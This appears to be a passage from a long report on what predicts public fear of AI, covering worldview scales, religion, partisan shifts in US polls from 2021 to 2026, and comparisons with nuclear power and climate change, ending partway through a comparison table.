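Kahan's hierarchy scale combines respect for authority with acceptance of inequality between groups. Psychologists often measure the two separately, as right-wing authoritarianism (a preference for order, tradition and obedience) and social dominance orientation (a preference for some groups to rank above others). Jovančević, Cvetković and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?*, used both measures to predict whether people see ChatGPT as a danger to humanity.

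The main sample was 472 Serbian adults, mostly young women, recruited through a university and social media. More authoritarian women saw more danger in ChatGPT than less authoritarian women with the same general attitude to AI. The link was weak, as a woman one standard deviation more authoritarian scored only about 0.13 standard deviations higher on danger. Among the roughly 130 men, the figure was 0.09, which could easily be due to chance in so small a group. The two figures are too close to suggest that the link differs between men and women.

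In a smaller German sample of 112 people, authoritarianism was not directly linked to seeing AI as a danger to humanity, but authoritarians had more negative attitudes to AI, and people with negative attitudes saw more danger. Social dominance was not directly linked to perceived danger in any of the samples. We can conclude little from this, because the three statements used to measure social dominance were only weakly correlated with one another.

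Authoritarians don't dislike every kind of AI. Jovančević and colleagues cite work by Asbrock and others which found that authoritarians strongly favoured AI for surveillance. Together with American conservatives' relative approval of predictive policing, this suggests that people who value authority judge AI by whose authority it supports, and a chatbot that answers anyone's questions supports no particular authority.

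All of these findings are tentative. Jovančević's group used volunteers and revised their models after seeing the data, so the results need to be replicated on a representative sample before anyone applies them to a whole population.

### Religion and spirituality

Religious groups were among both the most and the least favourable in the World Values Survey. The strict traditionalists were the least favourable of all 11 groups, but three other religious groups were between 60% and 61% favourable, close to the top. One of the three was poor and wanted more government help, and another was well-off and active in associations. Highly secular people who were open to immigrants and liberal about private life were 54% favourable, below the average.

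Being religious is therefore a weak predictor, by itself, of what someone thinks of AI. Among the strict traditionalists, those with more trust in institutions, more resources and more optimism about science viewed AI more favorably. The same factors mattered in several secular groups.

*Study Report*, by Travis M., describes an October 2025 survey of 403 American adults by the website Clearer Thinking. Participants rated their concern about 16 possible harms, from low-quality AI content to superintelligence, and the researchers averaged the ratings. People who called themselves more spiritual were slightly more concerned overall, while those who called themselves more religious were not. Some spiritual people may feel that machines devalue human consciousness or creativity, but the survey did not ask for reasons, and one small sample of volunteers is weak evidence.

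### What explaining 8 per cent means

Clearer Thinking's researchers tried to predict overall concern from 12 traits, including age, gender, education, income, knowledge of AI, religiosity and three measures of conservatism. Only gender and spirituality had clear links with concern, and the model explained 8% of the variance.

Variance is the average squared distance between people's scores and the overall average. A model that explained 100% of it would predict everyone's concern exactly, while one that explained none would do no better than guessing the average for everybody. At 8%, the typical error is only about 4% smaller than it would be from guessing the average. Even 8% is an overestimate, because 12 traits unrelated to AI would explain about 3% by chance in a sample of this size. Correcting for this leaves about 5%.

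The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg criticized cultural theory in the 1990s, mainly on the grounds that worldviews explain only a small part of the variance in how people perceive risk. The World Values Survey result of 0.7% seems to support his criticism.

But groups can differ noticeably even when group membership explains little of the variance. Suppose 55% of people in one half of a population are worried, and 45% in the other half. That 10-point gap would matter in an election, yet knowing which half someone belongs to would explain only 1% of the variance. Likewise, the 7-point gap between American men and women who expect AI to harm society explains about half of 1%. Anyone who dismisses worldviews because they explain little variance would have to dismiss gender too.

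Sjöberg's criticism is stronger when AI is compared with older hazards. Being a white man accounted for about a tenth of the variance in the risk ratings that Flynn and colleagues collected. Clearer Thinking's 12 traits, which did not include race, together explained less. Neither survey measured hierarchy and individualism against AI, so a good worldview scale might have done better, but nothing so far suggests that social position or values divide people on AI as sharply as they did on older hazards.

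Values may show up more clearly in which dangers people worry about. In the Clearer Thinking survey, conservatives were slightly less concerned than progressives about only two of the 16 harms, inequality and discrimination. Both are about equality, the subject of one of Kahan's two scales.

### General worry

Some people worry more than others about almost everything, and this can be mistaken for the effect of a worldview. In *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026) sorted 5,255 respondents to a Pew survey into four types by their answers to nine questions about AI. The most worried type, which they called "Extreme Alarm", made up 29%. In general, people in the types more worried about AI also worried more about speeding, drunk driving and other dangers on local roads.

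Rafe and colleagues took this as support for cultural theory because worries about different things went together. That is a weak test, partly because they measured demographic traits and political ideology but not worldviews. The theory also predicts that people will fear the dangers that fit their criticisms of society and play down the rest, as hierarchists did when they worried more about abortion and less about pollution. Someone who is alarmed by both chatbots and speeding drivers may just be anxious, or may tend to choose the highest rating in surveys. In Clearer Thinking's data, a single general level of concern accounted for about half of the variation across all 16 harms.

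### Is the explanation circular?

The social psychologist Sander van der Linden has criticised cultural cognition as circular, because researchers sort people by their opinions on equality and government and then use those groups to explain their opinions on other political subjects. He and other critics also object that Kahan's two scales do not separately measure fatalism, the belief that one's life is beyond one's control. That omission could matter for AI, since many Americans feel they have little control over its use in their lives.

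Groups defined partly by their opinions about AI are bound to differ in those opinions, so some researchers measure values separately. O'Shaughnessy's group asked about values first, and Flanders and Nungsari left AI out when they formed their groups. Statements about equal rights or government interference don't mention technology, so a link between them and fear of a reactor or a chatbot is a finding that might not have appeared.

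The reply is a better defence of the method than of the results. The measures that best predict views of AI, techno-scepticism and optimism about science, are themselves opinions about technology. When researchers group people by broad values that don't mention AI, the groups barely differ in their views of it. The studies used different questions and populations, which may account for some of this, but the more distinctive part of the theory has explained little about views of AI.

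### Do the scales work outside the United States?

The best-known worldview scales come from the United States and work less well elsewhere. In *Navigating the Cultural Maze*, Borozdina, Tumlison and colleagues (2024) gave a related set of 12 statements to 558 people in Arkansas and 1,374 in Seoul. They measured how consistently people answered the statements on each scale using Cronbach's alpha, which usually falls between 0 and 1. Researchers like to see a value near 0.7 or above. The hierarchy scale scored 0.68 in Arkansas but 0.36 in Seoul, so in Seoul it hardly measured a single outlook.

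The links between worldviews and environmental concern also differed between Arkansas and Seoul. Individualists were less concerned than other people in Arkansas but more concerned in Seoul. People who scored high on hierarchy were more concerned in Seoul, while in Arkansas hierarchy scores made no clear difference. *Cultural Worldviews and Public Risk Perception Regarding Climate Change in Japan* (Takagi and Takeda, 2025), however, found that people with hierarchical views saw less risk in climate change, as they do in America.

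Lord (2018), in *Cultural Worldviews and Risk Perceptions*, dealt with the problem by writing British scales. He tested them on 1,533 people, and they broadly predicted risk judgements in line with the theory. New scales would help within one country but make countries harder to compare, because British and American hierarchists would have agreed with different statements.

*Individualism-Collectivism and Risk Perception Around the World* used the World Risk Poll, which covers 150,000 people in 142 countries, and found that people in more individualist countries saw less risk in daily life, even after allowing for their own experience of harm. The pattern was similar but weaker among immigrants and their children, which suggests that some of the difference persists after people move.

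Some researchers expect the same for AI. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study of public discussion of ChatGPT, began from the hypothesis that individualism goes with more positive views. Yet Ipsos finds more optimism about AI in some less individualist countries, such as China and Indonesia, than in the United States. In the World Values Survey, too, religious and traditional countries were the most favourable group, at 66%, although many people in Egypt and Indonesia gave no opinion. People in individualist countries may fear everyday risks less and AI more. But these countries also tend to be richer and have older populations, so individualism may not be the reason, and a pattern across countries may not hold among individuals within a country.

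### Do worldviews cause the fear?

Almost all of this evidence comes from surveys that measure values and opinions at the same time. A person's values may shape what they fear, a frightening experience may change their values, or something else, such as their upbringing or the news they follow, may shape both their values and their fears.

Lord ran an experiment on 594 British adults to test whether worldviews cause fear. He reminded some of them of their own death, which psychologists have found can make people hold more firmly to their values, and exposed them to egalitarian ideas. This was meant to make them more egalitarian, which should then have changed their risk judgements if worldviews cause fear. Neither their worldview scores nor their risk judgements changed. Because their worldviews did not shift, the experiment could not show whether worldviews affect fear. It does suggest that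 worldviews are hard to shift in a single sitting, which makes this kind of test difficult.

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues assumed that values shape views of AI and not the reverse, because AI was too minor a part of public debate to change anyone's basic outlook. That was sensible in 2021. By 2026 many more Americans had used AI, and most expected it to reduce the number of jobs. Someone who loses work to AI may come to want a more equal society or a more active government. A survey would then find egalitarians worried about AI even though egalitarianism hadn't caused their worry.

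## Party and ideology

Partisan differences in Americans' views of AI have changed faster than worldviews usually do. Around 2021, conservatives were more wary of AI than liberals, but in September 2026 Democrats were almost twice as likely as Republicans to call its risks very serious.

### How the parties changed places

Some of the early evidence comes from five experiments that the marketing researchers Noah Castelo and Adrian Ward reported in *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*. In the first, 400 workers from the online marketplace Mechanical Turk read a short description of AI, including the worry that it might develop its own goals and hurt people. They then rated from 0 to 100 how risky it was to rely on AI for diagnosing illness, for driving cars and in general. People one standard deviation more socially conservative than others of the same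 age, sex, education and income rated driverless cars 0.22 standard deviations riskier and medical AI 0.14 standard deviations riskier. The difference for AI in general was 0.08, which could be due to chance.

Castelo and Ward thought conservatives were more sensitive to threat and uncertainty, which should matter most when a mistake could do serious harm. In their later experiments, conservatives trusted AI less only for tasks with serious consequences, which fits this explanation. But the experiments covered particular uses of AI and did not include AI with human-like abilities. Sensitivity to threat is also supposed to be a lasting trait, so it can't easily explain a divide that reversed within five years.

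Republicans and Democrats have converged on Pew Research Center's yearly question about concern and excitement over AI. Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited in both 2021 and 2023 (Tech Brew, 2025). By June 2025 the parties were level, at 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats, according to *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025). (Pew counts independents who lean towards a party as members of it.) Democrats had risen from 31% in 2021 and 46% in 2023, while Republicans had fallen from 59% in 2023. So concern first rose by similar amounts in both parties, and the gap then closed mostly because Republicans became less worried.

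Concern about AI causing the end of humanity has risen among liberals but hardly changed among conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023, compared with 61% and 44% in September 2026. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that between 18 and 21 September, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious.

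Neither series shows a full reversal. On daily life, Republicans went from clearly more worried than Democrats to about equally worried. On extinction, the two parties went from roughly equal worry to a wide gap. A reversal appears only when the two series are combined, which means comparing answers to different questions.

### Polls that find no gap

Several polls from 2025 found little or no difference between the parties. *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 2,519 adults for the University of Wisconsin–Madison, found that 85% of Democrats, 87% of independents and 84% of Republicans thought AI would be at least somewhat risky for society. Tech Brew listed three more surveys from 2025 in which the parties largely agreed about AI. Political alignment did not predict overall concern in Clearer Thinking's October 2025 survey.

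In Wisconsin, 48.7% of Democrats, 49.5% of independents and 47.0% of Republicans chose one of the two highest risk ratings. This suggests that the parties' similar totals for "at least somewhat risky" don't hide a difference in how strongly people feel, which could happen because nearly everyone chooses at least that rating. With perhaps 850 people in each of the two main parties, the survey was large enough to detect a gap of 20 points but might have missed one of 5.

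Odds, which helped to compare the gender gaps among experts and the public, also help to compare polls with very different totals. If D% of Democrats and R% of Republicans give a worried answer, then

odds ratio = [D / (100 − D)] ÷ [R / (100 − R)]

A ratio of 1 means Democrats and Republicans are equally worried, and a ratio above 1 means Democrats are more worried. The next table gives this ratio for the polls above and several others. Among the others, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) interviewed about 1,300 adults in the spring and again in the summer, and *Trump and AI* (2026) polled 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September. The Politico poll compared people who voted for Harris in 2024 with people who voted for Trump.

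| Interviews | Worried answer | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) | Gap (points) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, Pew | More concerned than excited | 46 | 59 | −13 | 0.6 |
| June 2025, Pew | More concerned than excited | 51 | 50 | +1 | 1.0 |
| October 2025, Wisconsin | One of the two highest risk ratings | 49 | 47 | +2 | 1.1 |
| February–March 2026, Annenberg | Negative impact on the US | 45 | 38 | +7 | 1.3 |
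| March 2026, Quinnipiac | Very concerned | 49 | 28 | +21 | 2.5 |
| March 2026, Quinnipiac | Very or somewhat concerned | 89 | 78 | +11 | 2.3 |
| June–July 2026, Annenberg | Negative impact on the US | 41 | 36 | +5 | 1.2 |
| September 2026, Politico | At least a moderate risk to humanity | 70 | 60 | +10 | 1.6 |
| September 2026, *Trump and AI* | Put safety before innovation | 80 | 73 | +7 | 1.5 |
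| September 2026, YouGov | Risks are very serious | 53 | 29 | +24 | 2.8 |

The intensity of worry explains little of this. Quinnipiac's gaps of 21 and 11 points have nearly the same odds ratio, and the Wisconsin odds ratio is about 1.1 whichever answers count as worried.

Wording matters more. Quinnipiac and Annenberg both interviewed people in March 2026 and got ratios of 2.5 and 1.3. Annenberg asked about AI's overall impact over ten years, and about a third of each party chose the option that good and bad would balance. Someone who sees both serious dangers and large benefits could choose that answer and also tell Quinnipiac that they are very concerned. This difference in wording makes it hard to say how wide the party gap is now. Annenberg's margin of error for a gap between the parties is about 7 points, so neither of its two gaps is clearly different from zero.

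Differences in question wording can't explain why the parties were level in 2025. Pew asked the same question in 2023 and 2025 and got different results. The Wisconsin question about how risky AI is for society also closely resembles YouGov's question about how serious AI's risks are.

The interview dates fit the differences between polls best. Democrats and Republicans were about equally worried in both 2025 polls in the table, and Democrats were more worried in every row from 2026. The Wisconsin report is dated June 2026, but its interviews ran from 7 to 16 October 2025, so it doesn't count against a gap that opened the following winter. Whether the gap has kept growing is less clear. Annenberg interviewed mostly the same people in both its surveys and found no growth between spring and summer, and YouGov found a wide gap in September but asked a different question. Asking the Wisconsin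 question again would be the clearest check.

### Which dangers divide the parties

Annenberg also asked what effect AI would have on 13 areas of life. In each area, a larger share of Democrats than Republicans expected a negative effect. The gap was 21 points on the environment (58% against 37%), 16 on jobs (66% against 50%), 15 on the economy (45% against 30%) and 14 on household utility bills (45% against 31%). It was only 7 points on competition with China, 6 on mental health and 4 on medical research.

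The widest gaps are mostly on subjects that divided Democrats and Republicans long before chatbots, so some of the party divide over AI may be an old disagreement about the environment and the economy applied to a new technology. The areas did not include AI escaping human control, which is not a traditional issue for either party. YouGov's extinction figures suggest that liberals and conservatives now differ on that too, so old disagreements can't explain the whole divide.

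In the spring survey, Democrats were also more likely than Republicans to worry that they would lose their job or some of their hours because of AI (35% to 21%). Among people who work, the shares were about 48% and 30%.

### Polls since October

The most recent national polls mostly measure whether people like AI or whom they trust with it, so they add little about danger. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) reports that 46% of Americans viewed AI favourably and 45% unfavourably in a survey from 1 to 5 October, compared with 42% and 51% a month earlier. Republicans were more favourable than average, which is consistent with the September polls. The overall improvement is harder to reconcile with YouGov's report of fast-rising concern, but changes of 4 and 6 points may be partly chance.

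In an AP-NORC poll conducted in September and published on 8 October, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. People in both parties were concerned about the pace (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten adults wanted the government to put a high priority on keeping AI under human control (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). This is consistent with the gap in YouGov's poll, because people can agree that the government should help keep AI under human control and still disagree about how likely humans are to lose control of it.

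Pollsters also disagree about which party voters trust more on AI:

- A New York Times/Siena poll gave Republicans a small edge, according to Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*.
- A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found a significant Democratic advantage.
- Navigator Research found a small Democratic advantage, with many people trusting neither party or unsure.
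- AP-NORC found that few Americans thought either party had the advantage.

*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that 56% of voters in NBC's exit poll for the November midterms called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But no national poll from November or early December appears to have published party figures on how dangerous people think AI is, so the latest reliable figures on the party gap are from September.

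### Why Democrats became the more worried party

The simplest explanation is that people worry more about a technology when a party they distrust is in charge of controlling it. Republicans would then be expected to be warier under Joe Biden, and Democrats under Donald Trump. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) supports this with a question asked under both presidents.

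| Little or no confidence in (%) | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 70 | 61 | 54 | 74 |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60 | 53 | 59 | 65 |

On government, Republicans went from 16 points more sceptical than Democrats to 13 points less sceptical, a swing of 29 points. No single series on the questions about danger shows such a reversal. The swing on companies was 13 points, but the national figure stayed at 59% because the two parties moved in opposite directions.

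Democrats don't seem to have lost faith in regulators in general. In March 2025, two months into Trump's second term, Anderson and Bishop found that 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively and 54% trusted the European Union to do so. Among Republicans, 54% trusted the United States and 33% trusted the European Union.

The order of events also fits the idea that distrust leads to fear. Democrats already distrusted American regulation of AI in March 2025, while the parties were still equally concerned about AI that June and October. If Slovic is right that people judge a hazard to be smaller when they trust the people managing it, a loss of trust could increase fear later. But most of a year is a long delay for that effect, and something else may have happened in between. Distrust also cannot explain why concern among Democrats rose by 15 points between 2021 and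 2023, when their own party held the White House. Concern rose almost as much among Republicans then, so the arrival of ChatGPT is the likelier cause.

If this explanation is right and a Democrat becomes president in 2029, Republicans should again become the more worried party, even if AI itself has not changed.

Elite cues are signals from party leaders and other prominent figures about which position their side takes. Trump has opposed slowing AI down because he fears China would gain the advantage. If Republicans were following his cues, their concern should have fallen as he became identified with the industry, and it did fall between 2023 and 2025. They should also approve of his AI policy. In *Trump and AI*, though, 77% of Republicans approved of his performance as president but only 40% approved of his AI policy, and 42% were not sure. 73% said safety mattered more than innovation,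 but only 28% thought Trump put safety first. Many Republicans either don't know his position or don't share it.

Democrats are much surer about Trump's AI policy than Republicans are. Among Democrats, 86% disapproved and only 10% were unsure. They may be reacting against Trump rather than following their own leaders, who have not yet persuaded voters that AI is a Democratic issue. This is hard to separate from distrust of the government, because Trump leads it. If Trump started warning about AI while still in office, the response would help tell the two explanations apart. If voters are reacting to his cues, Republicans should become more worried and some Democrats less so. If Democrats' worry comes from distrust of the people in charge, it should stay about the same.

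Democrats might also have become more concerned about AI because of hostility to technology executives, who have become more visible as political donors and allies. The Washington Times (2026) reported results from the Axios Harris Poll, which ranks companies by reputation. OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Meta, Nvidia and X also scored higher among Republicans. The gap for Anthropic, another leading AI company, was only 1 point.

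Anthropic did not have a wide partisan gap, which suggests that Democrats do not dislike AI companies in general. Earlier in 2026, Trump and his defence secretary had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, after the company refused to let the government use them for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Democrats may therefore judge a company partly by whether it is on Trump's side. The poll first included Anthropic in 2026, so there is no earlier figure to show whether the dispute changed its reputation. *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), by the polling firm Engagious, found that warnings from Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic persuaded liberals in particular, which suggests that liberals do not distrust everything such executives say.

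A last possibility is that few individuals changed their minds and the parties gained and lost members instead. That can change a party's average only slowly, because

change in a party's share = proportion of members replaced × (newcomers' share − leavers' share)

The share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government on AI rose by 20 points in about a year and a half. Party membership is far too stable for turnover alone to explain this rise. If 80% of newcomers and 40% of leavers had lacked confidence, half the party would have had to be replaced. Even if every newcomer had lacked confidence and every leaver had had it, a fifth of the party would have had to be replaced.

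Age explains little more of the widening gap between the parties. Adults under 30 lean Democratic, and their concern rose by 16 points between 2024 and 2026. But if their share of the Democratic Party is 8 points higher than their share of the Republican Party, that rise would widen the gap by only about 1 point. Most of the change must have happened among people who stayed in the same party.

Distrust of the government is the explanation with the best evidence, mainly because of the size and direction of the change in answers to Pew's question. But if distrust were the only cause, the gap should be widest on AI in government services. In Annenberg's survey that gap was 11 points, much smaller than the gaps on the environment and jobs.

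### Republicans against Republicans

Republicans hear contradictory views on AI from their own side. Gage treats the "Tech Right" and the "MAGA Populists" as separate factions. The Tech Right believes that AI will bring abundance, that regulation protects established companies and helps China, and that one federal law should override state AI laws. Its main political fund, Leading the Future, received $25 million each from the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and another $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman. The fund has one arm for Republican candidates and another for Democrats.

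The populists share Trump's politics but not his confidence in the AI industry. Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming* (2026) describes Amy Kremer, a former leader of the conservative Tea Party movement, as one of the most prominent conservative voices in the fight over AI. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri has pushed against AI in the Senate, breaking with Trump's hands-off approach, according to Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026). Smith's *AI loses a Dallas debate* (2026) and Nicastro's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* (2026) report that the argument is also taking place in conservative forums and magazines. In late November, prominent supporters publicly broke with Trump after he intervened in a struggle over the leadership of the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Scribner's *MAGA splinters further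 over Trump's Nvidia shocker* (2026).

Competition with China is the industry's strongest argument with Republican voters. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) noted that Trump's voters in the Politico poll were especially likely to prioritize staying ahead of other countries. Someone can want to stay ahead and still think AI is dangerous, which may help explain why most of Trump's voters saw a risk to humanity while Trump argued against slowing down.

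On other points Republican voters are closer to the populists. The Institute for Family Studies (2026), a conservative think tank, polled voters three times in 2025 on overriding state AI laws, as the Tech Right wants to do, and found overwhelming opposition in both parties. Annenberg's two surveys show Republicans moving further from the industry's position on data centres, the buildings full of computers that AI runs on. Between spring and summer 2026, the share of Republicans who opposed new ones in their area rose from 39% to 54%, while the share who expected AI to harm the country hardly changed, going from 38% to 36%.

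## How the pattern compares with nuclear power and climate change

Democrats and Republicans were about equally worried about AI in 2025, but their levels of concern diverged in 2026. Americans have argued about nuclear power and climate change for much longer. The widest gap is between women and men on nuclear power and between the parties on climate change. The party gap on climate change hardly existed in 1997.

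### Who opposes nuclear power

In March 2026 Gallup telephoned 1,000 adults and found that 53% opposed a nuclear power plant in their area and 45% favoured one (*The Environment*, 2026). Opposition was 67% among women and 38% among men. The other gaps were much smaller. Opposition was 58% among people of colour and 49% among white people, and 57% among Democrats and 43% among Republicans. It was 56% in households with incomes below $50,000 and 45% in those above $100,000.

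Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* (2025) reports the same gender gap in a larger survey, which asked about the country instead of the neighbourhood. Building more nuclear plants was favoured by 74% of men and 44% of women, so women's objection goes beyond living near one. Men were more favourable than women within each party. Republicans (69%) were more favourable than Democrats (52%), as they had been every time Pew asked since 2016.

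Support for nuclear power in Pew's surveys rose from 43% in 2020 to 59% in 2025, with gains of 15 points among Democrats and 16 among Republicans. Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* puts support in 2025 at 61%, one point below the highest figure since the series began in 1994. Opposition to a local plant fell from 63% in 2001 to 53% in 2026.

The parties may now be starting to separate on nuclear power. Kennedy and Kikuchi (2026) found in *Americans' Shifting Views on Energy Issues* that the share of Republicans who want the government to encourage nuclear power rose from 42% in 2022 to 54% in 2026. Among Democrats it rose from 32% to 38%, all of it in the first year. The gap grew from 10 points to 16, which is still smaller than the party gap on any other energy source.

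Age has no consistent effect. In Gallup's poll, 59% of people aged 55 and over opposed a local nuclear plant, compared with 47% of those aged 18 to 34. But among the same respondents, the youngest group was the most likely to say the country should put less emphasis on nuclear power (32%, against 27% of the oldest). The margin of error for an age gap in a sample this size is about 10 points, so chance could explain some of the inconsistency.

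### Why women's opposition has lasted

Researchers have tested ignorance more often than any other explanation for the gender gap, and have found little support for it. Women are less likely than men to give an opinion. In YouGov's *Environment and Climate Change* (2026), a June survey of 1,109 adult citizens, 30% of women and 9% of men did not know whether the United States should use more or less nuclear power. But the figures for coal were similar, at 28% and 6%, so women's uncertainty is not specific to nuclear power. The gap in opposition also widens when the unsure are left out, with 41% of the remaining women and 18% of the remaining men wanting less nuclear power.

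Charles Brody's *Differences by Sex in Support for Nuclear Power* (1984) found that women's greater concern about safety accounted for much of their lower support for nuclear power. Davidson and Freudenburg's *Gender and Environmental Risk Concerns* (1996) reviewed several dozen studies and found little support for the idea that women worry more because they know less. It found more support for the ideas that women give more weight to health and safety and that they have less trust in the institutions that run risky technologies.

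Concern about safety fits the recent data best. When Pew asked opponents of nuclear power for their main reason, 44% mentioned safety and 14% toxic waste. A reactor almost never harms its neighbours but could harm them catastrophically, and women were less willing than men to take even the much milder gamble in Borwein's survey. The accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011 reminded each generation of the worst case. Women who want clean electricity also have an alternative they like better, since 71% of women want more emphasis on solar power, compared with 61% of men.

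Trust is harder to assess. If women's opposition came from distrust of particular companies or regulators, the gender gap should appear in only some countries. But Pew found that men were more favourable than women in 18 of the 20 places it surveyed in 2019 and 2020. Women might trust institutions less nearly everywhere, but such a widespread difference would be hard to distinguish from caution.

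### Who worries about climate change

On climate change, party matters far more than anything else. *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (Kennedy and Pula, 2026) reports a March 2026 survey of 3,524 adults in which 75% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans thought the Earth was warming mostly because of human activity. The gap has been at least 46 points in every Pew survey since 2016. In the 2026 survey, 68% of Democrats and 22% of Republicans thought climate change was already doing a great deal or quite a bit of harm to people in the United States.

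Women and men differ little on whether humans are causing climate change and somewhat more on how much harm it will do. In YouGov's June survey, 60% of women and 57% of men thought human activity was changing the climate, while 38% of women and 29% of men expected it to do a large amount of harm to the country over the next 50 years. The gender gap in concern also seems to be growing. The 19th (2025), a news site that covers gender and politics, reports that in Yale University's surveys women were 7 points more likely than men to be concerned about global warming in 2014 and 12 points more likely in 2024.

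Racial differences follow the older pattern but are modest. YouGov found that 56% of white, 62% of Black and 65% of Hispanic respondents blamed human activity for climate change. The sample included only 138 Black and 167 Hispanic respondents, so either group's gap with white respondents could be due to chance.

In Pew's survey, 61% of adults under 30 accept that humans are warming the planet, compared with 40% of those 65 and over. Nearly all of that difference is among Republicans, among whom the share falls from 39% of the youngest to 8% of the oldest. Among Democrats, it is between 73% and 78% at every age.

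The party gap on climate change is wider among more educated people. Among Democrats, 90% of those with a postgraduate degree blame human activity, compared with 63% of those with no more than a high school education. Among Republicans, the figure is about a fifth at every level. The gap is 43 points among the least educated and 70 among the most. Identity-protective cognition could explain this, because educated people know better which answer their own side gives and are better able to defend it. A lack of scientific knowledge would not explain it, since the gap should then shrink with education.

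### Conservative white men

In *Cool Dudes* (2011), the sociologists Aaron McCright and Riley Dunlap looked for a white male effect in views on climate change. They combined ten national Gallup surveys from 2001 to 2010 and compared conservative white men with all other adults on five answers that they counted as denial of climate change.

Among conservative white men, 29.6% thought the effects of global warming would never happen, compared with 7.4% of other adults. Conservative white men were also more likely to reject the idea that human activity was the main cause of recent warming (58.5% compared with 31.5%) and to think the news exaggerated the problem (65.1% compared with 29.9%). The differences were even larger for those who said they understood global warming very well.

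Comparing conservative white men with everyone else mixes up four things, because "everyone else" includes liberals, women and people of colour. McCright and Dunlap therefore estimated a model with a separate term for each, which in simplified form is

log odds of denial = a + b₁ × conservative + b₂ × white + b₃ × male + b₄ × conservative white man + other traits

Being conservative, white and male at once went with more climate change denial in general than the separate effects of the three traits predict, as Kahan's account of the white male effect implies. The coefficient for the combination, b₄, would be zero if the effects simply added up, but it was positive even after the researchers controlled for nine other traits.

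The parties moved apart throughout the decade, so the combined ten-year figures don't exactly describe either 2001 or 2010. The study also can't show that conservative white men were defending their standing, because Gallup did not ask about motives. Some of them may have been following the politicians and broadcasters they trusted.

### How the climate gap opened

In 1997 just under half of both Democrats and Republicans thought the effects of global warming had already begun, as Dunlap reported for Gallup in *Climate-Change Views: Republican-Democratic Gaps Expand* (2008). By 2008 about three quarters of Democrats and four in ten Republicans thought so. The latest figures, from March 2026, are 82% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans, according to Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S*.

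The same report shows that in 2001, 72% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans attributed warming to pollution from human activities. In 2026 the shares were 90% and 28%. The gap widened from 20 points to 62, and the 24-point drop among Republicans contributed more to this than the 18-point rise among Democrats.

Republican leaders had not always doubted the danger of climate change. President George H. W. Bush signed the United Nations climate treaty in 1992. Voters began to split by party in autumn 1997, when Bill Clinton's Democratic administration campaigned for the agreement to cut emissions that countries concluded in Kyoto that December, while business groups advertised against it. Krosnick, Holbrook and Visser (*The Impact of the Fall 1997 Debate about Global Warming on American Public Opinion*, 2000) surveyed Americans before and after the campaign. They found that the public as a whole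 had hardly changed its mind, but that strong Democrats and strong Republicans had moved further apart.

Conservative organisations supplied arguments for doubt. *The Organisation of Denial* (Jacques, Dunlap and Freeman, 2008) examined 141 English-language books that played down environmental problems and found that more than 92% had links to conservative think tanks. Coal and oil companies also had a large financial interest in the outcome and were closer to the Republican Party than to the Democratic Party.

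On climate change, voters may have reacted against the other party as much as they followed their own. *Party Cues in the News* (Merkley and Stecula, 2021) analysed decades of news coverage and found that Democratic politicians appeared in climate stories more often than Republican sceptics did. It concluded that Republican voters had become more sceptical largely in response to Democrats' messages. The most famous messenger was the former vice-president Al Gore, whose film *An Inconvenient Truth* came out in 2006.

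Politicians divided by party more slowly than this suggests. John McCain, the Republican candidate for president in 2008, supported a limit on emissions with tradable permits. In June 2009 a bill to create one passed the House with only eight Republican votes, then died in the Senate. After that, Republican politicians had little to gain by supporting such a policy.

Recent changes in worry about climate change have come mainly from Democrats. According to Gallup, an average of 49% of them worried a great deal about it between 2009 and 2016, and an average of 69% have since 2017. The Republican average fell from 15% to 11%, with a record low of 6% in 2026.

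### The three subjects side by side

No pollster has asked identical questions about the danger of nuclear power, climate change and AI, so the table below uses two pairs of similar ones. In March, Gallup asked about a nuclear plant in the respondent's area and, in nearly the same words, about a data centre to support AI. YouGov's question on whether climate change would do a large amount of harm to the country is closest to Pew's February question on whether AI would have a negative effect on society. Pew did not publish comparable party figures for that question, so the AI party gap in the last column comes from Annenberg's summer survey of AI's expected effects on the country.

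Each number is the gap in percentage points, and a plus sign means that the first group named is the more worried or opposed.

| Groups compared | Nuclear: oppose a local plant | AI: oppose a local data centre | Climate: large harm to the US | AI: negative effect on society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | +29 | +8 | +9 | +7 |
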